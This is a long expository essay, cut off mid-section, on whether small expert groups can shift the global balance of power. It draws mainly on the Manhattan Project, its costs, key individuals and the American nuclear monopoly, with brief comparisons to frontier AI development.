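# Whether small expert groups can create technologies that shift the global balance of power

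## What counts as a small expert group, and as a shift in the balance of power?

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and political strength among states. It usually changes slowly, as some populations and economies outgrow others. New technologies can change it faster, and some of the best-known ones began with a few specialists. Historians and international relations scholars disagree about whether those specialists changed which states were strong or only started work that far larger organisations finished. The question has become practical because a few companies now develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI).

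The atomic bomb is the standard case, and whether a small expert group created it depends on whom one counts. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one further reaction. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. These early steps involved only a handful of people, but the American project that followed was far larger. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), it employed a thousandth of the country's population at its peak, which is well over a hundred thousand workers. President Harry Truman,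 who was not a physicist and had not helped build the bomb, had the final say over dropping it on Japan.

Originators have the key idea, builders turn it into a working technology, and controllers decide how to use it. The atomic bomb had a handful of originators, enough builders to fill a city, and a few controllers, who were a president and some advisers. A small group therefore originated the bomb, but a small group did not build it. A small group also controlled it, but only because of the offices its members held. One person can have two roles. Robert Oppenheimer was among the physicists who saw that fission might permit a chain reaction, and he later helped to run the project, but neither role gave him command of the finished weapon.

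There is no agreed size for a small group, but a sensible working definition is dozens or hundreds of people, few enough to know one another's work, with skills that a government could not quickly replace. Headcount alone can mislead, because some people are much harder to replace than others. Ord describes the uranium route to the bomb as needing an extraordinary amount of low-skilled labour. The project needed these workers collectively but could have replaced nearly any one of them, whereas a few of the designers would have been hard to replace. A small group can be necessary to a technology without being anywhere near sufficient to create it, and many claims about the power of experts treat a necessary group as if it were sufficient.

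### Measuring national power

Political scientists disagree about whether power is the ability to produce desired outcomes or a stock of capabilities, as Lind (2024) explains in *Back to Bipolarity*. The first definition is closer to what people care about, but outcomes can be observed only after a contest, so most measures of power count capabilities.

The simplest measures of national power are military forces (soldiers and spending) and economic output, usually gross domestic product (GDP). Troop numbers and budgets don't reflect the quality of equipment or how well the army fights, and GDP overstates the power of countries with huge, poor populations.

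Composite indices combine several counts. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives for every year from 1816 to 2022. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each component one takes the state's share of the total for all states, then averages the six shares:

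CINC = (share₁ + share₂ + share₃ + share₄ + share₅ + share₆) ÷ 6

A state with 10 per cent of the world's soldiers, 10 per cent of its military spending and 4 per cent of everything else would score 6 per cent.

None of CINC's six components measures technology. A country that built the first atomic bomb would raise its score only through the money, energy and people it used, so the index is a poor way to judge how inventors affect the balance of power. Some of its rankings are also odd. Lind points out that CINC shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviets were falling behind technologically, and ranks India as the world's third power in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

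The political scientist Michael Beckley makes the more basic objection in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that gross figures mislead because they count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A big population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it, and only what is left can be used abroad. Net resources are hard to observe directly, so Beckley suggests approximating them by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If two countries have equal GDP but one has four times as many people, its score is a quarter of the other's because its GDP per person is a quarter as large.

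Lind tested such measures against the states that historians agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990. GDP and Beckley's product both separated the great powers from the rest, but GDP per person alone did not. Great powers often had much smaller economies than the leading state. The middle half had a GDP between 17 and 45 per cent of the leading state's, with a median of 27 per cent. The Soviet Union kept up a worldwide rivalry with the United States for decades, though its GDP never exceeded about 44 per cent of American GDP. A technology can therefore shift the balance of power without making its owner the strongest state, if it lifts a state into the group of serious rivals or drops one out of it.

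Analysts can still disagree when they use a good measure. Beckley uses net resources to highlight China's weaknesses, while Lind uses Beckley's formula and concludes that China is already a superpower. Much of the disagreement comes from the benchmark. China may look burdened compared with the United States but very strong compared with the great powers of the past two centuries.

Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, doubt that any universal measure of power is possible, because power depends on the opponent and the setting. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. They add that major innovations change which resources make a state powerful. Railways raised the value of steel, the internal combustion engine that of oil, and nuclear weapons that of uranium.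 An invention can therefore strengthen a state whose scientists had no part in it, such as one with large oil reserves.

A shift in the balance of power should appear as a change in a state's position relative to its rivals, preferably on more than one measure. An impressive weapon is not proof of such a change. Lind notes that nuclear arms strengthen a country's defences but are not enough to make it a great power, and Pakistan is an example.

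### From an idea to a lasting gain

A new method of fighting can win a campaign without shifting the balance of power in the winner's favour. Between the world wars, the German army learned to combine motor vehicles and radios in fast armoured attacks, which it used to defeat France in six weeks in 1940. Five years later, Germany was in ruins and under occupation. Its enemies had learned the same methods and had more factories, fuel and men.

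A shift in the balance of power can reasonably be called lasting if the technology's first owner is still stronger than it would have been without it, even after rivals have had time to copy or counter it. Weapons often fail this test. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose advances and long-run economic change have often moved the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude. It was a tool for merchant shipping, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. OpenAI sells a general-purpose technology, so it has an interest in this argument, but the historical point does not depend on that interest. If the point is right, secret weapons, which best fit the picture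 of a few powerful experts, may not be representative of the technologies that shift the balance of power.

Between a group's work and a lasting shift there are five steps:

1. Originators have the key idea.
2. Builders turn it into a technology that works, on a scale that matters.
3. The state that holds it gains a lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next holder.
4. Controllers make effective use of it, in war, in bargaining or in the economy.
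5. The gain outlasts the lead.

More people usually join at later steps, so the originators' share of the credit shrinks. The process can also stop at any step. Ord counts five major powers that tried to make an atomic bomb during the Second World War. All of them had taken the first step, but only the United States completed the second before the war ended. If the steps were independent, a project with an 80 per cent chance at each would get through all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real steps are not independent, because a government that cares enough to pay for the second will probably work hard at the fourth. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to be wary of accounts that treat a brilliant idea as enough to change the balance of power.

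### Would someone else have done it?

Even if a group took the first step and everything else followed, it may have made less difference than it seems. If others would soon have had the same idea, the technology would have been developed anyway, and the group changed only when that happened and perhaps which country came first.

The classic treatment of this problem is the sociologist Robert Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), which uses the word "multiples" for discoveries that several scientists make independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Two other sociologists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, had listed about 150 cases in 1922. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) adds many from Nobel Prize-winning papers, including the several that proposed the Higgs mechanism in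 particle physics. These cases suggest that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem.

In Merton's account, individuals still matter because a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would together make the same discoveries, but later. Merton also saw a weakness in the evidence: lists of multiple discoveries record the people who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If only one or two teams are trying, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for some years.

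In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collects estimates of how often separate teams pursue the same idea. He points out that a list of famous cases cannot provide an estimate, because nobody compiled it as a sample of all ideas. Structural biology offers a more complete record, since nearly everyone who works out the shape of a protein deposits the result in a shared data bank before publishing. Two or more teams had been working independently on about 2.9 per cent of the proteins in that record. A 1966 survey of American academics implies a similar figure for a typical research project, while disputes between rival US patent applicants suggest a far lower one.

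Clancy uses these rates to forecast how likely an idea is to stay lost. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is *p* a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. With *p* at 2 or 3 per cent, that chance is between 54 and 67 per cent, so most ordinary ideas would probably stay lost for two decades. With *p* at 10 per cent, it falls to 12 per cent. Clancy assumes the 10 per cent rate for ideas that people can recognise in advance as important. There is good evidence that the rate is higher for such ideas, since the most sought-after group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. On this view, the important discoveries at risk of staying lost are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

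The bomb fits this pattern rather well. According to Ord, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau (in 1934) thought of a neutron chain reaction in the five years before the discovery of fission. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard tried to keep it quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published that spring. Physicists would still have had the idea in 1939 if any one of these men had been missing.

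When an idea was less obvious, fewer people were likely to find it independently. Fermi's team had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and physicists and chemists took four years to notice. The American bomb programme overlooked the need for fast neutrons in a uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained it, and the German programme seems never to have considered them. The American, British and Soviet programmes all gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium, but small teams made them work after the war with engineering techniques that already existed. In Clancy's view, the main body of human knowledge is robust but its finer details are not. Those details can decide who wins a race to develop a technology.

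A group can matter a great deal even if it changes only when a technology arrives. The first atomic bombs were ready in the last weeks of a world war, and two years later there would have been no war in which to drop them. A group has little influence over the balance of power if rivals would have matched its discovery within a month, but a lead of several years may give it a lot if those years come at a critical time. Whether someone else would have done the same thing is also a separate question for each role. Another physicist would have had Szilard's idea, but another country might not have paid for the factories, and another president might not have given the same orders.

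Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run them. Pruet and colleagues estimate that today's largest models used more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which was not true of copying a file about the atomic bomb, though running the model still takes compute.

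In AI, too, separate groups often reach the same result at about the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) observes that the learning architectures that came to dominate AI in the 2010s emerged from several laboratories at nearly the same time. In November 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, about four hours apart. The timing is weak evidence that they worked independently, since a company with a finished proof has every reason to release it quickly once a competitor publishes. Better evidence comes from the Chinese science reporter 张 (2026), who writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, as one would expect from two groups working separately. If either company had dropped the problem, the other would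 very probably have proved the theorem anyway.

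## How many people did it take to make the atomic bomb?

About half a million people worked on the American atomic bomb, perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them scientists, yet the usual story features only about twenty people. That smaller number is an attempt to identify the people without whom the work would have failed or come too late, and it is much harder to defend than the total.

### From fission to full commitment

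After the discovery of fission in December 1938, the American government took almost four years to commit fully to building a bomb. Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939, but their letter did not reach him until 11 October, when his friend Alexander Sachs, an economist, met him to discuss it. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), an official history from the US Department of Energy, Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money but was persuaded over breakfast the next morning. He appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. The government first funded the work in February 1940, with $6,000.

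Britain moved faster, thanks to two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need far less of the rare, light form of uranium than other physicists had assumed. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they warned the British government that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Their head of department, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, passed the paper on, and it led to a government committee codenamed MAUD. As the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes, they could not join the committee because they were refugees, so they served as consultants.

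By July 1941, Britain's MAUD committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. In May, a U.S. National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Arthur Compton had told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, not to expect a bomb before 1945. Compton's panel was right about the date, but the British forecast prompted Bush to act.

Meanwhile the British had been sending their papers to Briggs since about March and hearing almost nothing back. Oliphant flew to the United States in late August to find out why. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he discovered that Briggs, whom he described as "inarticulate and unimpressive", had locked the papers in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then went to Berkeley to see Ernest Lawrence, who ran the country's leading nuclear physics laboratory.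 Oppenheimer joined the meeting. Holden (2018), in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, concludes from the archives that Oliphant broke secrecy rules there to speed up the work.

On 9 October Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Bush's colleague James Conant announced an effort that *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account, calls "all out". That effort was still mostly research. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project got high priority for scarce materials.

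### The workforce and the bill

From the discovery of fission to August 1945, the American programme cost $1.83 billion, which Ord converts to about $30 billion in 2016 money. The government spent only $15 million of this before September 1942, and over a hundred times as much in the three years after. In his encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling's book has the same title), the historian Wellerstein puts average spending in 1944 at $2.5 million a day, which means the project spent as much every six days as it had in total before September 1942.

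These sums were large for a research project but not for a country at war. At the 1944 peak, the bomb took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and its total cost equalled nine days of war spending. By Ord's figures, the United States spent nearly three times as much on military clothing. The B-29 bomber, which dropped the bombs, also cost more to develop and produce than the bombs did.

The familiar figure for the workforce is 125,000, the number of people on the contractors' books at the peak in June 1944. It leaves out everyone who had already left or had not yet arrived. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) finds around 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, based on a once-secret personnel report. It estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the end of the war, or roughly one American in 250. This estimate assumes an average turnover of about 17 per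 cent a month and counts twice anyone who left and came back. Ord puts the total labour at about 220,000 person-years, or a little over five months per worker.

Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, lost a fifth of its workers in an average month, with three people resigning for every one dismissed. Managers kept hiring, and the plant still got built, which is good evidence that individual construction workers were replaceable.

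Nobody carefully counted the scientists. The Atomic Heritage Foundation gave Ord an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. This is hard to reconcile with the personnel report, where Wellerstein finds at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos. The gap may exist because the report covers only contractors' staff, not soldiers, and because some scientists came and went. Even 6,000 is far more than the dozens or hundreds of people in a small expert group.

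Scientific work also accounted for only about 8 per cent of the project's spending, with 4 per cent going to Los Alamos and 4 per cent to other research and development. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced the uranium for the bomb, received 60 per cent. Across the whole project, about two-thirds of the money was spent on building plants and a third on running them.

### Insight and grind

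The project's cost understates what the scientists contributed, because a government at war could not simply hire more of them. Ord divides the work into insight and grind. Insight is the sudden progress that very talented people can make, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress from spending more money or employing more people with ordinary skills. There is no sharp line between the two, and most steps needed some of both.

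The early steps required nearly all insight. Hahn and his colleagues had to recognise fission, and other physicists had to see that it could start a chain reaction. Then someone had to realise that plutonium, an artificial element, could replace the rare form of uranium. Designing the plutonium bomb also required mainly insight. Ord doubts that the Americans would have managed it in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky.

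Most of the labor went into separating the rare form of uranium from the common one. The two are chemically identical, so the work was extremely slow and needed enormous plants. By contrast, the uranium bomb was fairly easy to design. Plutonium production was between the two in difficulty, since chemists had to devise new processes and engineers then had to run them on an industrial scale. Conant seems to have recognized how large an effort was needed even before the project received major funding. The Nuclear Museum quotes his warning in September 1941 that nothing significant would happen unless the country went into the job "with everything we've got".

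Money could sometimes make up for missing insight. In May 1942 the scientists advising Bush could not tell which of four ways of producing material for a bomb was best, so they recommended pursuing all four at once, where a poorer country would have had to guess. The Americans ended up with two different kinds of bomb, one uranium and one plutonium, and dropped them three days apart. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium one and yielded fewer weapons.

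A technical insight could also have saved a great deal of work. Centrifuges, which the Americans abandoned during the war, later proved about 50 times more efficient than the methods used at Oak Ridge, according to Ord. If a few engineers had found the right design in 1942, the project might have avoided much of the cost of the Oak Ridge plants, its largest expense.

Ideas are easier to copy than the labor needed to carry them out. When the Soviet Union began its main effort, it knew that a bomb was possible, and its spies had learned a good deal about how the Americans had made theirs. Even so, estimates that Wellerstein has seen put the Soviet workforce at about 600,000, a share of the population similar to that of the American project. Those estimates may not count people the same way the American records do, but nothing in them suggests that having the ideas in advance made the project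 small.

### Five countries, one bomb

By 1941, all five countries that tried to make a bomb had able physicists and at least some government backing. The table follows Ord and Gosling.

| Country | Government support | Position at the end of the war | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from October 1939, major from September 1942 | Working bombs of two kinds | Three slow years at the start |
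| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Partner in the American project | Too little industry to spare |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939, never major | Reactor experiments that fell short of a self-sustaining reaction | Lost scientists, uncorrected errors, other priorities |
| Soviet Union | Official from 1939, cut back after the 1941 invasion, moderate from 1943 | Growing research programme, with a first test in 1949 | Invasion, shortage of uranium |
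| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Laboratory research only | Scarce materials, including uranium |

Ord calls this something of a natural experiment, though it is a messy one. The British and Americans pooled their work, Soviet physicists learned from both, and two oceans separated American factories from the fighting. Still, the comparison suggests that having the best ideas first did not determine which country got the bomb. Britain was ahead on theory in 1941 but had no way of building the plants. It is uncertain how much British ideas helped the Americans. Groves called British help "helpful but not vital", but elsewhere said that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

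Germany is the hardest case to explain, because it had enough industry to try. It spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. Ord attributes Germany's failure mainly to a shortage of exceptional scientists and to mistakes that nobody caught. For example, German physicists mismeasured the properties of graphite, ruled it out for reactors and never checked again. Wellerstein thinks Germany deliberately chose not to pursue a bomb. When the German army reviewed the work in early 1942, it judged a bomb technically feasible but too slow, expensive and risky to build for a war it expected to win soon.

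Both explanations are probably true, but the army's choice better explains the size of the German effort. One good physicist could have corrected the graphite error, but Germany would still have needed government money to build facilities like those at Oak Ridge.

The countries that went ahead did so partly because their experts were too optimistic. The MAUD committee priced a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost over 40 times as much. In November 1941 Compton's panel put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. During 1942 Bush and Conant recommended a programme costing $400 million, less than a quarter of the final cost. German scientists, according to Wellerstein, had a more accurate idea than Frisch and Peierls of how much uranium a bomb would need. Their better estimates may well have helped to discourage Germany, while underestimates helped to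 persuade the United States to go ahead, in which case experts influenced these decisions even when they were wrong.

### Did individuals make the difference?

Oliphant's trip is the favourite example of one person changing the outcome. Briggs had kept the British papers for about five months without acting on them, but the American programme was expanding within weeks of the meeting in Berkeley. Wellerstein credits Oliphant with getting the attention of Bush, Lawrence, Compton and the chemist Harold Urey.

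The dates don't fit this story well, however. Gosling records that Bush and Conant received a draft of the MAUD report through their own liaison office in London in July 1941, over a month before Oliphant arrived. Lawrence had been campaigning for faster work since early that year. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its authors' high standing in Washington, which did not depend on who delivered it. Oliphant very likely sped up the programme, especially through Lawrence, but Bush already had the findings that Briggs had kept in his safe, and the work would probably have accelerated before long anyway.

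Wellerstein thinks that a delay of a few months could easily have meant no bomb before the end of the war. But a margin that small would make a great many people decisive. If a project finishes three months before its deadline, anyone who saved it more than three months was necessary to its success. That could include Oliphant, and equally a little-known engineer at Oak Ridge. Ord's list of influential people gives the appointment of Groves, an army engineer rather than a physicist, as a major turning point.

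The case is stronger for the émigré scientists as a group. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel prizes left Germany soon after Hitler came to power, as did half of the country's published nuclear physicists. Frisch, Peierls, Szilard, Teller and Fermi were all refugees from Nazi or Fascist rule. No country could have trained replacements of that quality during the war, so their emigration weakened the German programme and strengthened the British and American ones. But the scientists left because of what the Nazi and Fascist governments did, so they did not cause this shift by their own power.

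The ideas themselves, however, seem not to have depended on any one person. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should be usable in a bomb, the Germans did so in July, and the British early in 1941. Szilard's experience suggests that a lone insight may be worth little if it comes too early. He had the idea of a chain reaction more than five years before Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer, patented it, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. According to Ord, the patent played no part in Britain's later decision to take atomic weapons seriously.

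Ord's list is also biased by hindsight, as he admits, because it selects people who turned out to matter. It has eighteen names, counting two of Szilard's allies. Three are heads of government, two are Soviet spies and one is Briggs, who is included for slowing progress. Frisch and Peierls are missing, although their memorandum started the British programme. A fair test would need a list of everyone who tried to influence the bomb's development or use, including those who failed. Szilard would be on it several times, for a patent that changed nothing, for a letter that produced a weak committee and $6,000, and for a petition in 1945 that never reached Truman.

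The successful attempts all reached someone with money through few intermediaries. The roles of originator, builder and controller leave out the job of carrying an idea from a laboratory to a head of government, which mattered a great deal in 1941. Washington had unusually few intermediaries. Wellerstein points out that Roosevelt got all his information from Bush and approved a vast programme, apparently without consulting anyone else. Having so few decision-makers allowed a small group of experts to have great influence. Wellerstein thinks that if more people had been involved, the government might easily have delayed the project or turned it down.

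### The supposed race with Germany

The scientists' advice also carried weight because they believed, on very little evidence, that Germany was ahead. Frisch and Peierls admitted in 1940 that they had no information that anyone else had thought of a bomb. But because the underlying theory was public, they found it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already making one. Frisch later said that the idea had seemed reasonably obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

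Compton reasoned the same way on a larger scale. In June 1942 he warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. His fear appears to have been sincere, but it also served his aim of speeding up the American programme.

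Compton was right that German physicists were thinking along similar lines, but he misjudged their government. The German army had decided against a major effort a few months before the United States began one. The Allies learned this only gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, but Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any real doubt remained. The American mission that followed the invading armies into Europe reported in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* acknowledges that there is little evidence for the claim that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy, had reported the German decision as early as 1942.

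Ord defends the decision to race as reasonable, even though it rested on a mistaken belief. Germany had started early and could have afforded a serious attempt, and the prospect of Hitler as the only leader with the bomb was bad enough to justify acting on a modest probability. This defence is strong for 1942 but much weaker for 1944. Racing also had a drawback, because signs of the American work slightly accelerated the German programme. German leaders were similarly ill-informed about the Americans, and Ord thinks they would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how large the American effort was becoming.

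The episode suggests that experts can help set a state's course when only they can describe a threat and nobody can check their claims. American officials could not judge for themselves whether a German bomb was likely, and they had little intelligence to test the physicists' fears against. But the officials also had to be willing to listen, and Roosevelt's government already feared Germany and had money to spend. German physicists had experimental evidence by April 1942, three months before the Americans, that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach. But they did not use it to press for a much larger programme, and their government had other uses for the money.

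Scientists also found it far easier to start the project than to call it off. Einstein said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing." By the end of 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have understood that Germany would not be the target. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but the others stayed and continued the work.

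## What did the United States gain by having the bomb first?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949, but its gains from this are hard to find. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much, and there is little sign that it helped the United States get anything from the Soviet Union. If a technological lead ever gives a state power over others, it should have done so then, because the United States was also by far the richest country in the world, and its main rival was recovering from a war that had killed more than twenty million of its people.

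### Japan's surrender

On 26 July 1945 the Allies told Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction", without mentioning a new weapon. An American bomber destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August, and Truman threatened to keep bombing until Japan gave in. On 9 August Soviet forces invaded Japanese-held Manchuria and the Americans bombed Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

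The effects of the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack on Japan's decision to surrender are hard to separate because both shocks came within three days. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives most weight to the Soviet attack, because Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would help them negotiate better terms. The historian Richard Frank gives more weight to the bombs. The US Navy's history office, the Naval History and Heritage Command, agrees with Frank. It argues in *The U.S. Navy's Role in the Development and Employment* that only Emperor Hirohito could make the military surrender and that the bombs convinced him to do so.

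In *Compelling with the Bomb?* (2024), the political scientists Downes and Glaser doubt that anyone can establish whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion mattered more to Emperor Hirohito's decision to surrender, but they think the bombs played at least a significant part. By 7 August most of the cabinet knew that more atomic bombs might follow, yet the ministers remained divided, even after the Soviet invasion, and Hirohito had to intervene in person. Since neither event persuaded the cabinet, and Hirohito acted only after both, it is most plausible that both contributed.

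The Soviet Union would probably have invaded even without Hiroshima, although Ord thinks this is unclear. Stalin had promised his allies in February 1945 that he would attack Japan within about three months of Germany's defeat, and the three months ran out on 8 August. Hiroshima probably brought the invasion forward only by days.

How many lives the bombs saved depends on what would have happened without them. Many estimates of the deaths in an American invasion of Japan were far higher than the toll of the bombings. Ord argues that an invasion was necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, a demand he traces to an unplanned remark by Roosevelt in 1943.

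Who occupied Japan mattered more for the balance of power. According to Ord, the United States used the bomb partly to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share of control there. On 16 August Stalin asked to occupy half of Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, and Truman refused. Japan became an American ally and later the world's second-largest economy, whereas Germany and Korea, which both armies had entered, split into hostile states. If the bombs ended the war even a few months early, keeping the Soviet Union out of Japan may be the most valuable thing the United States gained from them. But the Soviet invasion may have hastened the surrender just as much.

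### Compared with conventional bombing

The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 people at once and about 140,000 by the end of the year. The Nagasaki bomb killed around 60 per cent as many. Conventional bombing could be just as deadly. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, some 300 American bombers set fire to Tokyo and killed up to 100,000 people. By Ord's figures, conventional area bombing killed about 400,000 civilians in Japan during the war, and about 1.7 million across the six countries he lists. American aircraft had burned more than sixty Japanese cities without bringing about a surrender, so the number of deaths alone cannot explain why the atomic bombs had such an effect.

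The atomic bomb let a single aircraft do the work of hundreds. Weight for weight, plutonium was about two million times as powerful as the best earlier explosive. Explosive power per dollar did not make a similar jump. Ord estimates that one more plutonium bomb probably cost more than an equivalent amount of TNT, at least before counting the cost of delivery. He thinks the remarkable military effect was on morale, because the weapon was new and extremely frightening.

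### Few bombs and few bombers

The American arsenal was also much smaller during the monopoly than the word "monopoly" suggests. The table gives the official count from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and the higher series Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Weapons, Department of Energy | Total yield in megatons, Department of Energy | Weapons, Gartner |
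|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Shortly after the war, officials expected to make 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year, plus six uranium bombs. By the official count, the country added seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), Groves was struggling to hold together the parts of the Manhattan Project that produced bomb material, and technical trouble threatened to close part of the Hanford plant. The armed forces also lacked trained teams to assemble the few bombs they had. Someone who was present when Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947 recalled that the president "looked grim and gray".

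The United States also had limited means of delivering the bomb. Only the B-29 could carry it, and only with special modifications and a specially trained crew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air*. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, there were 60 modified bombers in late 1948, and a war in Europe might already have been over by the time they had crossed the Atlantic.

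American planners estimated that they would need about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. By either series in the table, the stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the Soviet test. The American monopoly therefore ended before the United States could build the arsenal its planners thought necessary to win a war against its main rival. Because the United States kept the size of its stockpile secret, even a small one could still frighten the Soviet Union, but American leaders knew how few bombs they had to back up any threat.

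### Eastern Europe and Berlin

The bomb did not secure the better settlement in Europe that some American officials had hoped for. When the foreign ministers of the main Allies met in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and refused to give way over Romania and Bulgaria. By the spring of 1948, communist governments ruled those countries as well as Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

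The United States doesn't seem to have made any nuclear threats over Eastern Europe, so it would be wrong to say that such threats failed there. Downes and Glaser looked for every case since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat, and found no American case between Japan in 1945 and Cuba in 1962. Truman had few bombs, the Soviet army was already in place in most of the region, and the American public had just finished one war. A lead in a technology is worth little to the people who control it if they have no demand important enough to justify using it.

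The Berlin blockade came closer to testing the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1948 the western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of Germany, and the Soviet Union responded by closing the land and water routes to West Berlin. McCauley, in *Cold War 1949–1953*, describes Stalin's motives as defensive, though Stalin's goal was communist control of the whole city. The monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade.

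The American monopoly on the bomb may have limited what Stalin did after he blockaded Berlin. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, proposed sending armed convoys through the blockade, but Truman considered an airlift less risky. In July 1948 the United States also sent 60 B-29s to bases in England, according to the history site Project 1947, but Truman resisted pressure to move the atomic bombs from civilian to military custody. The Soviets harassed some transport aircraft but did not shoot them down, and they lifted the blockade in May 1949 without gaining the city.

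Fear of the bomb is one explanation for this restraint. Another is that the Soviets expected the airlift to fail, as Cox notes in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, so they had no reason to risk a war by attacking it. Once it had clearly succeeded, they could stop it only by an act of war against three countries. The bomb presumably made war a worse prospect, but the Soviet Union was exhausted and might have avoided a major conventional war too. Downes and Glaser class Berlin in 1948 as deterrence, which means using a threat to stop a state from doing something. The bomb may have helped the western powers keep what they already held, but nobody can identify anything new that they gained from it.

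### The statistical dispute over nuclear threats

Political scientists have compared many disputes to find a more general answer. Much of their work concerns compellence, the use of threats to make a state do something it otherwise would not, such as give up territory. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence.

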